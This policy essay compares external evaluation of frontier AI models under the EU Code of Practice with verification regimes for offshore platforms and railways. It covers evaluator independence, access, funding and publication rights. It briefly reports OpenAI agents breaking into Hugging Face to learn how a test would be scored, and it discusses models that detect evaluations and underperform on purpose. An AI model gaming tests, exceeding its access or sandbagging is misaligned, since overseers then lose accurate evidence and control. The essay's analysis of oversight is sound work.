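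The investigation at OpenAI shows how much investigators can miss on a short visit. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, had planned two days on site. After early drafts of their report had gaps, OpenAI agreed to two more visits and supplied more complete records. The investigators still had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. They also had far more material than people could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They did identify a main motive for the models' behavior, which was to understand how the test would be scored.

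Charnock and colleagues conclude that assessments should be continuous, because developers change their models and monitoring too often for the findings of a three-week inspection to stay valid. They also point out that if visits are occasional and need a company's agreement, the company may be readiest to invite evaluators when it expects a good result. They base their recommendation partly on the American nuclear regulator, which stations at least two resident inspectors at each power plant. This comparison supports continuous assessment better than it supports the arrangements AI companies are making, because a nuclear inspector works for the regulator and the plant cannot choose someone else.

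They recommend that embedded evaluators have the same access as the company's own risk assessors, that the company give reasons whenever it refuses a request, and that serious findings it leaves unresolved go to its board or a similar body. The evaluators in the pilot at Anthropic and the investigation at OpenAI had no power over what either company did next.

### Reviews of Anthropic's written risk reports

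Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which explain why it considers certain risks from its models to be low. They resemble the Code's Model Reports, except that they are public. METR has reviewed several of them and judged Anthropic's reasoning, which pre-release testers seldom have to do.

The first external assessment was a pilot, in which METR reviewed Anthropic's argument from the summer of 2025 that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Sabotage here means actions by the models themselves that could contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic extended the argument to future models within certain limits. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions, so METR could see what the public version left out.

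By March 2026 the procedure had become more elaborate. METR reviewed the 11 February version of the Claude Opus 4.6 sabotage report, then a revised version that Anthropic sent on 3 March. It published both reviews with an appendix on how they differed, and promised to write another if the final public text changed in a way that affected its opinion (METR, 2026). It used evidence from the report, Anthropic's published account of the model, outside research and non-public material. It also used its own estimate of the model's "time horizon", the length of task the model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need (METR, 2026). METR could therefore compare some of Anthropic's claims with measurements that Anthropic had not made.

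In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, summarizes Anthropic's case and concludes, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

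METR criticised the safety argument without saying that the risk was high. A verifier might likewise tell an oil company that its calculations fail to show that a firewater pump is big enough, without knowing whether it is. Testing the model alone could not have produced METR's finding, because the fault lay in the step from the evidence to the claim. The finding answers Major Holden's question of whether the safety case itself was adequate.

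The adverse verdict had modest consequences. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public report, and published its original review beside one that took the expected changes into account. The verdict appears in the updated review, so the planned changes had evidently not satisfied METR. Claude Opus 4.6 was already in use, so the verdict came too late to affect its release. But it gave outsiders a reason to trust the report less, which they would not have had if METR had reported only to Anthropic.

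These reviews do not assess a whole safety case. The May review covered one section of one report, and Anthropic chose the reviewer. In October and November 2026, METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, one on misalignment in high-stakes settings and the other again on automated research. Repeated reviews of the same subject let readers see whether a company has fixed an argument that failed an earlier review.

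### The September 2026 commitments

In September Dario Amodei published an essay committing Anthropic to embedded evaluators whether or not its competitors did the same. Charnock and colleagues summarise this commitment as continuing access for an outside team, with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Sam Altman then promised employee-like access at OpenAI, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. OpenAI also plans to let outside groups test its models during training, when a developer can still change them relatively easily.

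On 18 September Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), this will include attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Embedded evaluators can also follow decisions during training, talk to employees and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work.

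Anthropic acknowledged that many details were unsettled and that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. It will also pay Accenture, although, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in how widely they use it. Anthropic presents that experience as an advantage. It may help Accenture judge how models behave in ordinary companies, but it is less obviously useful for judging whether a model is deceiving its trainers.

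In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out what the company looks for in evaluators. They should understand how tests can mislead, for instance when a model only pretends to accept its training. They should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

Two groups of critics doubt that giving evaluators access will be enough. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how anyone can ensure that the results are useful. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, object that the developer controls the terms whether it pays the evaluator or only grants access. They want evaluators to distinguish between what passed, what failed and what they could not assess because information was missing,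 so that a company gains nothing by withholding information. Their organisations work in AI evaluation and would benefit from a broader market for it, but that does not make the proposal less useful.

### The dispute over publication

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But on 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over publication. Its account of the talks came from two unnamed people.

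The companies worried that evaluators working in their offices would carry trade secrets to rivals. Ideas under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. The worry is reasonable, since evaluators on site will overhear things that remote testers would not. But another person told Reuters that judging a model's risk may also require information the company regards as a trade secret, and that this leads to arguments and redactions.

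According to Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators published until at least 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic replied that the account did not apply to all of its work. It said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports. It said that it usually removed secret details, and that evaluators could say so when the cuts were large.

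Anthropic's reply confirms part of the account. A right to approve a report is editorial control, even if it is temporary, and the company could help inexperienced evaluators correct mistakes by commenting on drafts instead. OpenAI's position is closer to what it promised, but even a small cut can matter, because removing a single figure can leave a conclusion unsupported. Charnock and colleagues propose a better test, in which the evaluator states whether a redaction is material to its conclusions. Amodei's essay had proposed a similar limit on the company, allowing Anthropic to remove sensitive or confidential information but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

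Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause, which would let a developer block publication of an assessment altogether as long as the public learned its purpose and dates. This might persuade a reluctant company to take part, but it would also let the company suppress a verdict like the one METR published in May.

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, so it is among the evaluators that Anthropic says can decide for themselves what to publish. It is unclear from the announcement how long a newer evaluator would need Anthropic's approval to publish.

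## Independence and competence rules compared

| | Offshore verifier (ICP) | Rail assessment body (AsBo) | External evaluator under the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the checker | The duty holder | Normally the proposer | The signatory |
| Who pays | The duty holder | Normally the proposer | The Code does not say, but the signatory must ensure adequate resources |
| Whether in-house checkers qualify | Possibly, if their line of management is separate enough | Yes, as type B or C | No |
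| Legal test of independence | No past or present responsibility for what the checker examines, and enough distance from any management system that has had such responsibility | No part in designing, making, operating or maintaining the system, and no pressure that could affect judgement | No financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory, and freedom from its control in reaching conclusions |
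| Who certifies competence | Nobody; the duty holder must satisfy itself | A national accreditation or recognition body | Nobody; the signatory explains its choice to the AI Office |
| Who can remove an unfit checker | The duty holder, if necessary under pressure from HSE | The accreditation or recognition body, by suspending or withdrawing the checker's status | The signatory; the AI Office can give the results less weight |

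On wording alone, the Code has the strictest test of independence. It bars financial dependence outright, and no employee can meet it.

The Code is less strict about earlier involvement than the offshore and rail tests. In the biological weapons example, the engineer who designed the filter could leave the company, set up a firm with many other clients, and return a year later to test it, unless a conflict of interest policy stopped her. Both of those tests would exclude her.

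A strict test can also leave a model with no outside check, because a company that searches for a qualified evaluator and finds none may still release the model. A railway in the same position could at least use an accredited assessor from a separate department.

The regimes differ most in who decides whether an assessor qualifies. On railways, an accreditation or recognition body must approve the assessor and continues to check it afterwards. Under the Code, the developer chooses the evaluator and judges its independence, so a developer that interprets "dependence" leniently may use an evaluator that a rail accreditor would have rejected.

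### An evaluator with one main client

The Code's ban on financial dependence would exclude a small biosecurity firm that earned 80% of its income from the company whose filter it tests. If a railway assessor depended on one client to the same degree, the accreditation body would have to decide whether the fees amounted to improper pressure. Offshore, only the general wording about objectivity could exclude such a firm.

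Income share is an imperfect guide to independence, though. A global consultancy might earn less than 1% of its income from testing the same filter, yet hope to earn far more by installing the company's models for other businesses. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter on embedded evaluators rules out other significant commercial business with AI developers. Kalkar and colleagues would also stop evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. They borrow the idea from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars American financial auditors from selling certain other services to their audit clients.

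A checker can have many clients, depend on none of them, and still have a reason to please each one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could try another. Duty holders, proposers and signatories can also take their next job to a different checker, so the same incentive can arise in all three regimes.

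### The Gujarat audit trial

The best evidence on what this incentive does comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which required certain polluting factories to have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory paid its auditor, which it chose from those the regulator had approved.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial with 473 of these plants. The old system continued for 240 plants. For the other 233, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their figures were close to the repeat measurements.

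Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust). The repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%, so the auditors passed roughly seven out of every eight plants that broke the limit. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. Under the new arrangements, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters cut it most.

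Some auditors worked under both systems during the trial and reported more truthfully under the new one, so a few dishonest firms do not fully explain the old results. The regulator's approval of the auditors had not been enough to keep them honest either.

Two things limit how far the result applies to oil platforms, railways and AI. The researchers changed payment, assignment and checking together, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from ending auditors' financial dependence on their clients. Much of it may have come from the repeat measurements alone. Random assignment also requires enough interchangeable auditors, who are easier to find for chimney measurements than for tests of biological risk.

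The largest difference is that the engineers could measure the same chimney again and compare their result with the auditor's. If an AI evaluator reports that a filter is hard to defeat, no agreed measurement would show that the report is wrong. A second team could still attack the same version of the filter with the same time and access. If the second team defeated it in an afternoon, someone would have to explain why the first team had not. The offshore equivalent would be sending a different verifier to repeat a random sample of deluge tests.

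The Gujarat auditors also seem to have known that their figures were false. An AI evaluator that wants to stay on good terms with a developer can be lenient without lying, for example by choosing a slightly easier test and reporting the result accurately. The trial did not measure this kind of bias, but it does make checkers' assurances about their own independence less persuasive. All but one of the 30 offshore verifiers surveyed said that duty holders had no influence on their work, and an auditor who falsified readings would have said the same.

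### Donors with stakes in AI companies

Evaluators that take no fees need other funding, and in AI much of it comes from philanthropy. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that philanthropic funding only moves the conflict of interest. He maps connections among AI companies, wealthy investors, charities associated with effective altruism (a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good) and the Forum's member organisations. He finds that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among all three.

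The Code's test probably doesn't cover dependence on a donor who merely owns shares in the signatory. It concerns dependence on the signatory, its subsidiaries and its associates, and such a donor is unlikely to be any of these. The rail rule is broader because it refers to pressures and incentives in general, but an accreditor would still have to show how the donor's shares could affect a particular assessment.

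Bak-Coleman would rather ask whether a reasonable outsider would trust the evaluator. He takes this test from METR's own conflict of interest policy, which tells staff to imagine publishing every detail of a possible conflict and to ask whether an unaffiliated reader would then trust the assessment materially less. He asks readers to imagine an evaluator of oil companies funded by a charity that oil investors had set up. He expects critics to reply that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold theirs. He answers that his argument concerns the structure and how it looks, whatever the individuals intend.

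This is a good argument for disclosure but weaker evidence of bias. His map does not show that any donor influenced a finding, and METR's published verdict against Anthropic's report on automated research is some evidence against bias. A donor with shares in several competing developers may also have no clear interest in how a report on one of them turns out. But readers can't judge this unless the evaluator names its large donors and says what they own.

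*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) treats grants more favourably. It judges a resource by whether the provider can withdraw it at its own discretion, so a philanthropic grant counts as the evaluator's own for as long as it runs, whereas free computing credits from a company count as only partly under the evaluator's control. An evaluator could do well on this test and badly on Bak-Coleman's, or the reverse, because this one concerns who can stop the work and Bak-Coleman's concerns who benefits from the result.

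### Access that depends on goodwill

An evaluator may have its own funding, own no shares in the developer and employ none of its former staff, yet still need the developer's permission to test its next model. Even a government body can be in this position, as Anthropic showed in September 2026 when it refused to submit new models to the UK AI Security Institute.

Adan and colleagues draw on earlier research on academics who rely on technology companies. Even without censorship, these academics face unspoken pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardize their future access. In the biological weapons example, an evaluator that found a moderate weakness in the filter might slightly understate it. It might do so without being asked by the developer and without noticing.

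Adan and colleagues examined 12 African AI evaluation projects and three joint tests by government AI institutes. Among the African projects, evaluators who controlled the design of their tests but not the computers, funding or model access never had more than partial independence. This is partly because the researchers' definition of independence includes the ability to run and continue an evaluation. Their cases are still a useful reminder that an evaluator can design its own tests but lack the means to run them.

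The Code forbids "operational dependence" but does not define it. The term cannot cover every case of relying on a developer for access, because all external evaluators of unreleased models do so and none would qualify.

An offshore verifier can also lose a client by being too critical, but it is less vulnerable than an AI evaluator. The law requires the duty holder to have a verifier and to give it the information it needs, and a firm that loses one platform has many others to examine. An AI evaluator has far fewer possible clients and might have trouble keeping its staff if three developers refused to work with it.

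### The Forum's standard and its critic

Evaluators have tried to write rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of outside evaluators that one of them, the nonprofit Transluce, founded and chairs. In December 2025 it published AEF-1, which Transluce's *Governance* page describes as a standard and checklist for independent evaluations. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for a single evaluation:

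- enough technical access, at the least the freedom to put any question to the model
- enough computing power and time to explore and repeat tests
- the evaluator's control over scope, methods and how it presents the results
- openness about the methods

The evaluator must also disclose possible conflicts of interest, and the developer may not have organisational or financial control over it.

In a letter of September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum applies similar ideas to evaluators who work inside companies. It says that developers should not own or govern these evaluators, and that those inside each company should have different kinds of expertise. Evaluators should be able to speak directly to the company's board. The company should be allowed to redact their reports only for a limited time and only to protect specific interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property. The Forum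 also asks for protection against retaliation, including lawsuits, and for funding that continues after an unflattering report. It doesn't expressly say that the company must invite the same evaluator back.

After Bak-Coleman's first essay, people involved in the Forum referred him to AEF-1 as evidence that they had dealt with independence, but he was not persuaded. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), published on 3 December, he goes through the standard looking for conflicts that it would miss.

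Bak-Coleman's best point is about timing. The checklist question is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor. An evaluator who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman reports that one person working on METR's assessment of Anthropic in November was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the checklist entry was still "No". He also cites an evaluator who had consulted for OpenAI on persuasion risks and contributed to its published account of GPT-4o, then co-wrote a Transluce report that tested GPT-4o. Scientific journals normally look further back. *PNAS*, for example, asks about competing interests over the previous 48 months.

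METR publicly disclosed the talks, which counts somewhat in its favour, but the question on the form still failed to cover the conflict. The older British offshore rule is much shorter and would work better here, because its clause on compromised objectivity could easily cover someone negotiating for a job.

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 bans control by the developer under test but not by its competitors. OpenAI could in theory control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic, as long as the evaluator disclosed any shares OpenAI held. His example is Goodfire, which received investment from Anthropic in 2025 and which OpenAI announced as an embedded assessor in November 2026. He acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The rule still has this gap, and so does the Code, because its definition mentions only the signatory's side.

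Closing every gap in the independence rules by excluding people would rule out many of those who know how to test advanced models, because they learned to do it at the companies that make them. American heart associations use a less drastic method when they write treatment guidelines. They let an expert with ties to a competing product join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations those ties affect. An evaluation team could similarly let a former OpenAI employee help build the tests but have colleagues draw the conclusions.

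### Licensed verification organisations

AEF-1 relies on evaluators to report honestly about themselves. Several American states have begun to give that job to someone else through independent verification organisations (IVOs), which Kalkar and colleagues describe as licensed expert bodies that judge whether an AI system meets set criteria.

In September 2026, California passed the first law to classify and regulate independent verification organisations (IVOs). An organisation can obtain IVO status from a state agency by showing expertise, independence and documented methods, and those that want to act as IVOs need this status by 2028. However, developers do not have to use one. A law that Illinois enacted in July requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. The auditors must be competent and financially independent, but the law names no body to decide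 whether they are. European rail law requires the use of an assessor and also provides for an authority that approves assessors.

Connecticut will run a pilot with up to five IVOs. A company that passes verification can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases, which gives it a reason to take part but also a reason to look for a lenient verifier. An Ohio bill would let the state revoke an IVO's licence if the IVO lost its independence or its methods became obsolete. In Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months by an IVO licensed by the Department of Commerce. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reported in October that lawmakers were still learning about the pitfalls of compulsory audits.

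A licence alone would not fix the incentive that the Gujarat trial exposed, since the auditors there had the regulator's approval. Kalkar and colleagues also propose changing who pays the IVO. The law would require developers to pay fees into a common fund, and a separately governed administrator would choose an IVO for each job and pay it from the fund. A designation body would decide which organisations qualify and re-examine some of their work, chosen partly at random and partly because the stakes were high or somebody had complained. An IVO with serious or repeated faults would get no new work until the body had reviewed its status.

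This is close to the Gujarat treatment, which combined pooled payment, outside assignment and repeat checks, though Kalkar and colleagues base it on other precedents. One is the American board that oversees company auditors and collects its fees from the audited companies. Another is the fees that drug companies have paid since 1992 to fund the review of their products. Both depend on legislation. A voluntary fund would be easier to set up, but the companies could stop paying when they disliked the results.

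Others have proposed similar institutions. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a clearinghouse to provide accreditation and funding. It argues that safety claims still rest on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies selected. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* is modelled on the TÜV, the German inspection bodies associated with steam boiler safety, and urges governments to act before a disaster.

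A body that both licenses evaluators and hands out their work would have great power over them, and they might try to please it instead of the developers. To limit this risk, Kalkar and colleagues give the fund's administrator separate governance, although it sits under the designation body. They also suggest shielding the designation body from political changes, possibly by placing it outside government.

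### Areas of competence

A rail assessor can work only in the areas listed in its accreditation, such as rolling stock or signalling. An offshore duty holder has no such outside list, so it must itself ensure that its verifier's people are suited to the task.

Under the Code, the developer decides whether an evaluator knows enough about the relevant risk, and the Code's examples of suitable experience are mostly credentials. A microbiologist with a doctorate may be very good at judging whether an answer would help someone grow a pathogen but not know how to get that answer past a filter.

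Kalkar and colleagues would license evaluators for particular categories of work, much as rail accreditation does. If no single organisation had all the skills, several could work together under one that remained accountable. They also want evaluators to take proficiency tests like those in forensic laboratories, with some test cases hidden in ordinary work so that evaluators don't know when they are being tested. For biological safeguards, an examiner could plant a known weakness in a filter and see whether the evaluator found it. The result would be better evidence of competence than a list of degrees, though an evaluator who found the planted weakness might still miss a real one.

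### The argument that accreditation is premature

An accreditor needs a standard to check evaluators against, and AI evaluation has few settled methods. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find little consensus on how outsiders should assess a model, what they should cover, or how anyone should act on the results. Small changes in the wording of a question can change a score. An evaluator that gives the model too few attempts or poor tools may underestimate the model's capabilities, and even an accurate capability test does not measure risk.

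Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* adds that an AI system can give different answers to the same input, and that a system that passed last month may behave differently today. Fathom supports IVOs, so it has no reason to exaggerate the difficulty. If a government approved a test now, evaluators might keep using it after it was no longer adequate for newer models, and the public might trust an approved evaluator more than its methods justified.

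These are strong reasons not to certify particular tests yet, but much weaker reasons not to accredit evaluators. An AsBo had no standard test for discovering that sliding wheels could unlock a train door. Rail accreditors judge an assessor by its staff and samples of its work, and an accreditor could judge an AI evaluator the same way today. It could check whether the firm keeps proper records, whether it protects a developer's secrets and whether its team includes an engineer who designed the filter, none of which depends on the science of evaluation.

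Kalkar and colleagues, who stress how immature the methods are, reach much the same position. They would begin by checking expertise and quality management, and add approved methods as researchers validate them. Until then, evaluators should say when no reliable method can answer a question they are asked. This seems right, provided that the certificate makes clear what the accreditor checked. In 2026, somebody could verify that a firm employs competent biologists and has no ties to the developer, but not that its tests would find any dangerous capability.

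### The shortage of evaluators

Strict rules are of little use if hardly anyone can meet them. Kalkar and colleagues describe the pool of qualified evaluators as small and overlapping heavily with developers' staff and contractors. They also note that no criteria or institutions yet exist for certifying individual evaluators. Ziosi and colleagues find that rigorous external evaluation is concentrated in a handful of well-resourced organisations, because few others have the expertise, computing power and reproducible methods.

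A small pool of evaluators makes each of the conflicts above harder to avoid. If only four organisations can test for biological risk, and one employs a former member of the developer's staff while another shares a donor with the developer, rejecting both leaves only two to choose from. Researchers at the Center for Democracy and Technology, quoted by Kalkar and colleagues, warn that evaluators and company staff also share social networks and hold similar views about which AI risks matter, which could produce a "monoculture". Tests of financial or managerial independence would not detect these shared views.

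Accreditation could make the shortage worse at first, since a firm of five people may not be able to afford the paperwork. Kalkar and colleagues would accept simpler evidence from small firms, such as written protocols and declarations of interest, and use part of their proposed fund to train new entrants. Over time, a certificate could help an unknown firm compete with METR, whose reputation rests partly on work that developers invited it to do. Illinois's compulsory audits begin in 2028, and by then the same few organisations may also have staff working inside the companies they are supposed to audit.

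## Whether AI external evaluation does the same job

A company that has used external evaluators under the Code might say that outsiders check its models much as verifiers check oil platforms and assessment bodies check changes to railways. That claim rests on four premises:

- The evaluators are independent of the company.
- They check what its safety argument rests on.
- They see enough to judge it.
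- Their findings have consequences.

Even if all four are true, the claim treats two different jobs as one. An offshore verifier (ICP) examines parts of an installation. A rail assessment body (AsBo) judges both how a company managed the risks of a change and whether the results are suitable. An AI evaluator may do one of these jobs without the other.

### The premises against the cases

Independence is the easiest premise to accept, at least as the rules are written, because the Code's rule on financial dependence is stricter than the offshore and rail rules. But independence achieves little by itself, as QinetiQ's part in the Nimrod safety case showed.

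The Code makes tests central to the safety argument. The text by Samwald and colleagues requires a developer to define measurable risk tiers in terms of what a model can do, so a test score may largely decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards. An evaluator who measures the same ability is therefore checking something the argument depends on. Every checker on the Cambrian line was also doing this, but none had the job of finding the missing requirement.

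The Code gives evaluators no clear right to read the developer's safety argument, so they see much more of the model than of the argument about it. Charnock and colleagues write that most evaluations so far have used only an external interface to the model, which makes it hard to tell whether the developer's internal safeguards and practices are adequate. Offshore law gives verifiers a firmer right to information, though they too sometimes lacked the "line of sight" that Potter and Holroyd looked for.

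AI evaluators do not have much less power than the other checkers, since none of the three can stop a company from going ahead. In each regime, the company mainly has to record or explain its response. The AsBo's report matters more afterwards because any application to authorise a train must include it, whereas the Code does not require evaluators to write a report.

### A claim about cyberattacks, step by step

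Suppose a developer wants to release a model that writes and runs software. The Code requires the developer to analyse the risk that the model could enable large-scale cyberattacks, whether by making attacks much easier for people who could not manage them before or by making skilled attackers much more destructive.

The tier boundary in the developer's Framework is a 20% success rate at taking over a simulated company network without human help. All the figures here are invented. In the developer's test, the model succeeds in 4 of 50 attempts, or 8%. The developer concludes that the model is below the tier, that the existing safeguards are enough for such a model, and that the remaining risk is acceptable. The main safeguard is software that detects attacks in progress and blocks the accounts responsible.

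The conclusion depends on six steps:

| Step | Developer | External evaluator | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scenarios cover the ways the model could help attackers | Writes them | Has no duty to check them, but open-ended tests may expose a gap | Reads how the developer identified and modelled the risk |
| The test resembles a real attack | Chooses its own tests | Has to meet the same standard in its own tests | Reads descriptions of the tests |
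| The testers have drawn out everything the model can do | Tries to | Tries to, independently | Reads the methods and sees samples of the output |
| The score is below the tier | Sets the boundary and measures the score | Measures the score, but need not judge the boundary | Receives the boundary in the Framework and the scores in the Model Report |
| The safeguards hold | Tests them | Tests them by attacking them | Reads the results and the known limitations |
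| The remaining risk is acceptable | Decides | Has no required role | Reads the justification, but does not have to approve it |

Evaluators contribute most at the third and fourth steps. Suppose they give the model better tools and let it correct its mistakes, and it then succeeds in 12 of 50 attempts, or 24%. That puts the model above the boundary, although both teams tested it honestly.

The developer's own figure left little room for such a surprise. With 4 successes in 50 attempts, the 95% confidence interval extends to about 19%. The Code requires a safety margin that also allows for tests that understate the model's ability and for attackers who get round the safeguards, so a margin of one percentage point would be hard to defend.

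A weak set of scenarios can undermine the later steps too. The Code requires testers to match the skill of the attackers in the relevant scenario. If the developer has imagined only amateurs, the evaluators can comply fully with the Code without trying what a criminal group would try, and they have no duty to check the developer's scenarios. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically, and that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, partly because a model's abilities depend on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it.

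An evaluator also does not have to ask why the boundary is at 20%. The AI Office can ask early, because a developer has to confirm its Framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. At that point, however, the AI Office may know where the boundary is but not how close the new model comes to it.

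### The same steps offshore and on railways

The firewater pump and the electric train doors from the earlier examples raise similar questions:

| Step in the cyber claim | Firewater pump | Train doors |
|---|---|---|
| Complete scenarios | The list of critical elements leaves nothing out; the verifier comments on it | The hazard record leaves nothing out; the AsBo judges how the operator looked for hazards |
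| Relevant test | The required flow suits the fire; the verifier may question it | The safety requirement deals with wheel slide; the AsBo judges whether it does |
| Abilities fully drawn out | Tests run from the fire signal to the nozzles; the verifier examines a sample | Tests include sliding wheels; the AsBo examines the highest risks in depth |
| Score below the tier | The measured flow meets the standard; the verifier watches a test or reads the records | The doors meet every requirement; the AsBo samples the evidence |
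| Safeguards hold | The pump survives an explosion and stays in automatic mode; the verifier can check both | Staff keep testing the second speed signal; the AsBo checks that the manual tells them to |
| Acceptable remaining risk | The regulator accepts or rejects the safety case before operation | The AsBo judges the results, and the operator then signs a declaration |

An evaluator's work resembles the ICP's more than the AsBo's. Evaluators and ICPs both examine particular things on which a larger argument depends, and both can find that something does not perform as the company says. The evaluator is in some ways more active, because it runs its own tests, whereas an ICP might only read a technician's records. But the duty holder must invite the ICP's comments on the list of critical elements, while the Code has no matching requirement to invite evaluators' comments on the scenarios or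 the tiers.

An evaluator with an AsBo's task would also have to ask whether anyone who understands criminal hacking helped to write the scenarios, and why a model that succeeds in 19% of attempts is safe enough to release with existing safeguards. It might follow the blocking software from its design to the staff who respond to its alarms, and find that an attacker can get around it by opening a new account. It would then have to judge whether the developer's results were suitable.

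The Code does not require an outsider to reach a conclusion of that kind before release. Railway rules don't require an outsider either, because an AsBo may be an accredited or recognised department of the company making the change. But the Code does not require a developer to have even an internal assessor with that status review its Model Report.

### What can be said for the Code

The AI Office is an outsider, and it receives the whole safety argument. It doesn't depend on the developer for fees or for an invitation to test the next model, and it has the power to demand documents and examine the model. Its review may not be much shallower than HSE's review of a British oil platform, since HSE also assesses safety cases mainly on paper.

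External evaluation of AI is weaker in its timing because an AI developer, unlike an offshore operator, does not have to wait for the regulator's acceptance. In the cyber example, a review that ends a few weeks after release may come too late, because an attacker may need the model only briefly and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded its parameters.

The Code also leaves room for a broader outside review. Measure 8.1 mentions external assurance, and the developer must also reassess its Framework at least once a year, checking whether its processes suit the risks of its models and whether it has followed them. An outside auditor could do this reassessment, in a role fairly close to an AsBo's. But the developer may do it itself, and external assurance applies only "as appropriate", so the developers with the weakest safety arguments, who have the least reason to volunteer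 for outside review, may not receive it.

A better defence is that the ICP does not judge the whole safety case either. Offshore law gives that task to the regulator, so it would be unfair to criticise evaluators for not doing it. The ICP and regulator together should be compared with the evaluator and AI Office together. On that comparison, evaluators are a reasonable counterpart to ICPs, but the AI regime lacks a body that must accept the argument before operation begins.

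On railways, the AsBo's broad remit matters most for significant changes that need no authorisation, because its judgement may be the only independent one before the change goes ahead. The Code gives external evaluators a narrow remit, like that of the offshore ICP, and requires no prior approval. Neither the offshore nor the rail regime combines these two features for significant risks.

### Whether the analogy breaks down

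AI models change faster than platforms or trains. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks as the developer adjusts the model or the software around it. Risk can also accumulate through gradual change, and Potter and Holroyd cite the accident at the Texas City oil refinery as a warning of this. The offshore remedy is to refer material changes to the verifier. The Code similarly requires a developer that deliberately makes a material change to a model to finish a new risk assessment before putting the changed version on the market.

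A model can also become more dangerous without any change by its developer, because someone outside the company may find a better way to use it. An old pump's output doesn't increase in this way. The Code partly allows for this, since better test methods can be a reason to update the Model Report, but the developer has to notice them first.

The lack of agreed performance standards is not unique to AI. Offshore duty holders write their own standards, and many of those have been vague. But their engineers can at least calculate how much water it takes to control a fire of a given size. There is no accepted way to calculate a number of real attacks from a 20% success rate on a simulated network. Ziosi and colleagues point out that most standards for managing AI risk date from before general-purpose models and deal with systems built for narrow tasks.

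The Code is more exact about attackers when it covers protecting models against theft. There it defines one class of attacker as roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. It gives no such definition of the attackers whose skill evaluators should match in the cyber tests. An evaluator could use the theft definition for these tests, so that readers would know what kind of attack the 8% figure represents.

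The analogy is weakest where the model can affect the result. The Code's definition of deception includes a model that detects an evaluation and deliberately underperforms. A pump can't do that, although its crew can leave it in automatic mode for the test and switch it to manual afterwards. Testers can reduce the problem by examining the model's internal activity or training it further, but they may be unable to rule it out. The concern already has some practical basis, since the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so mainly to learn how the test would be scored.

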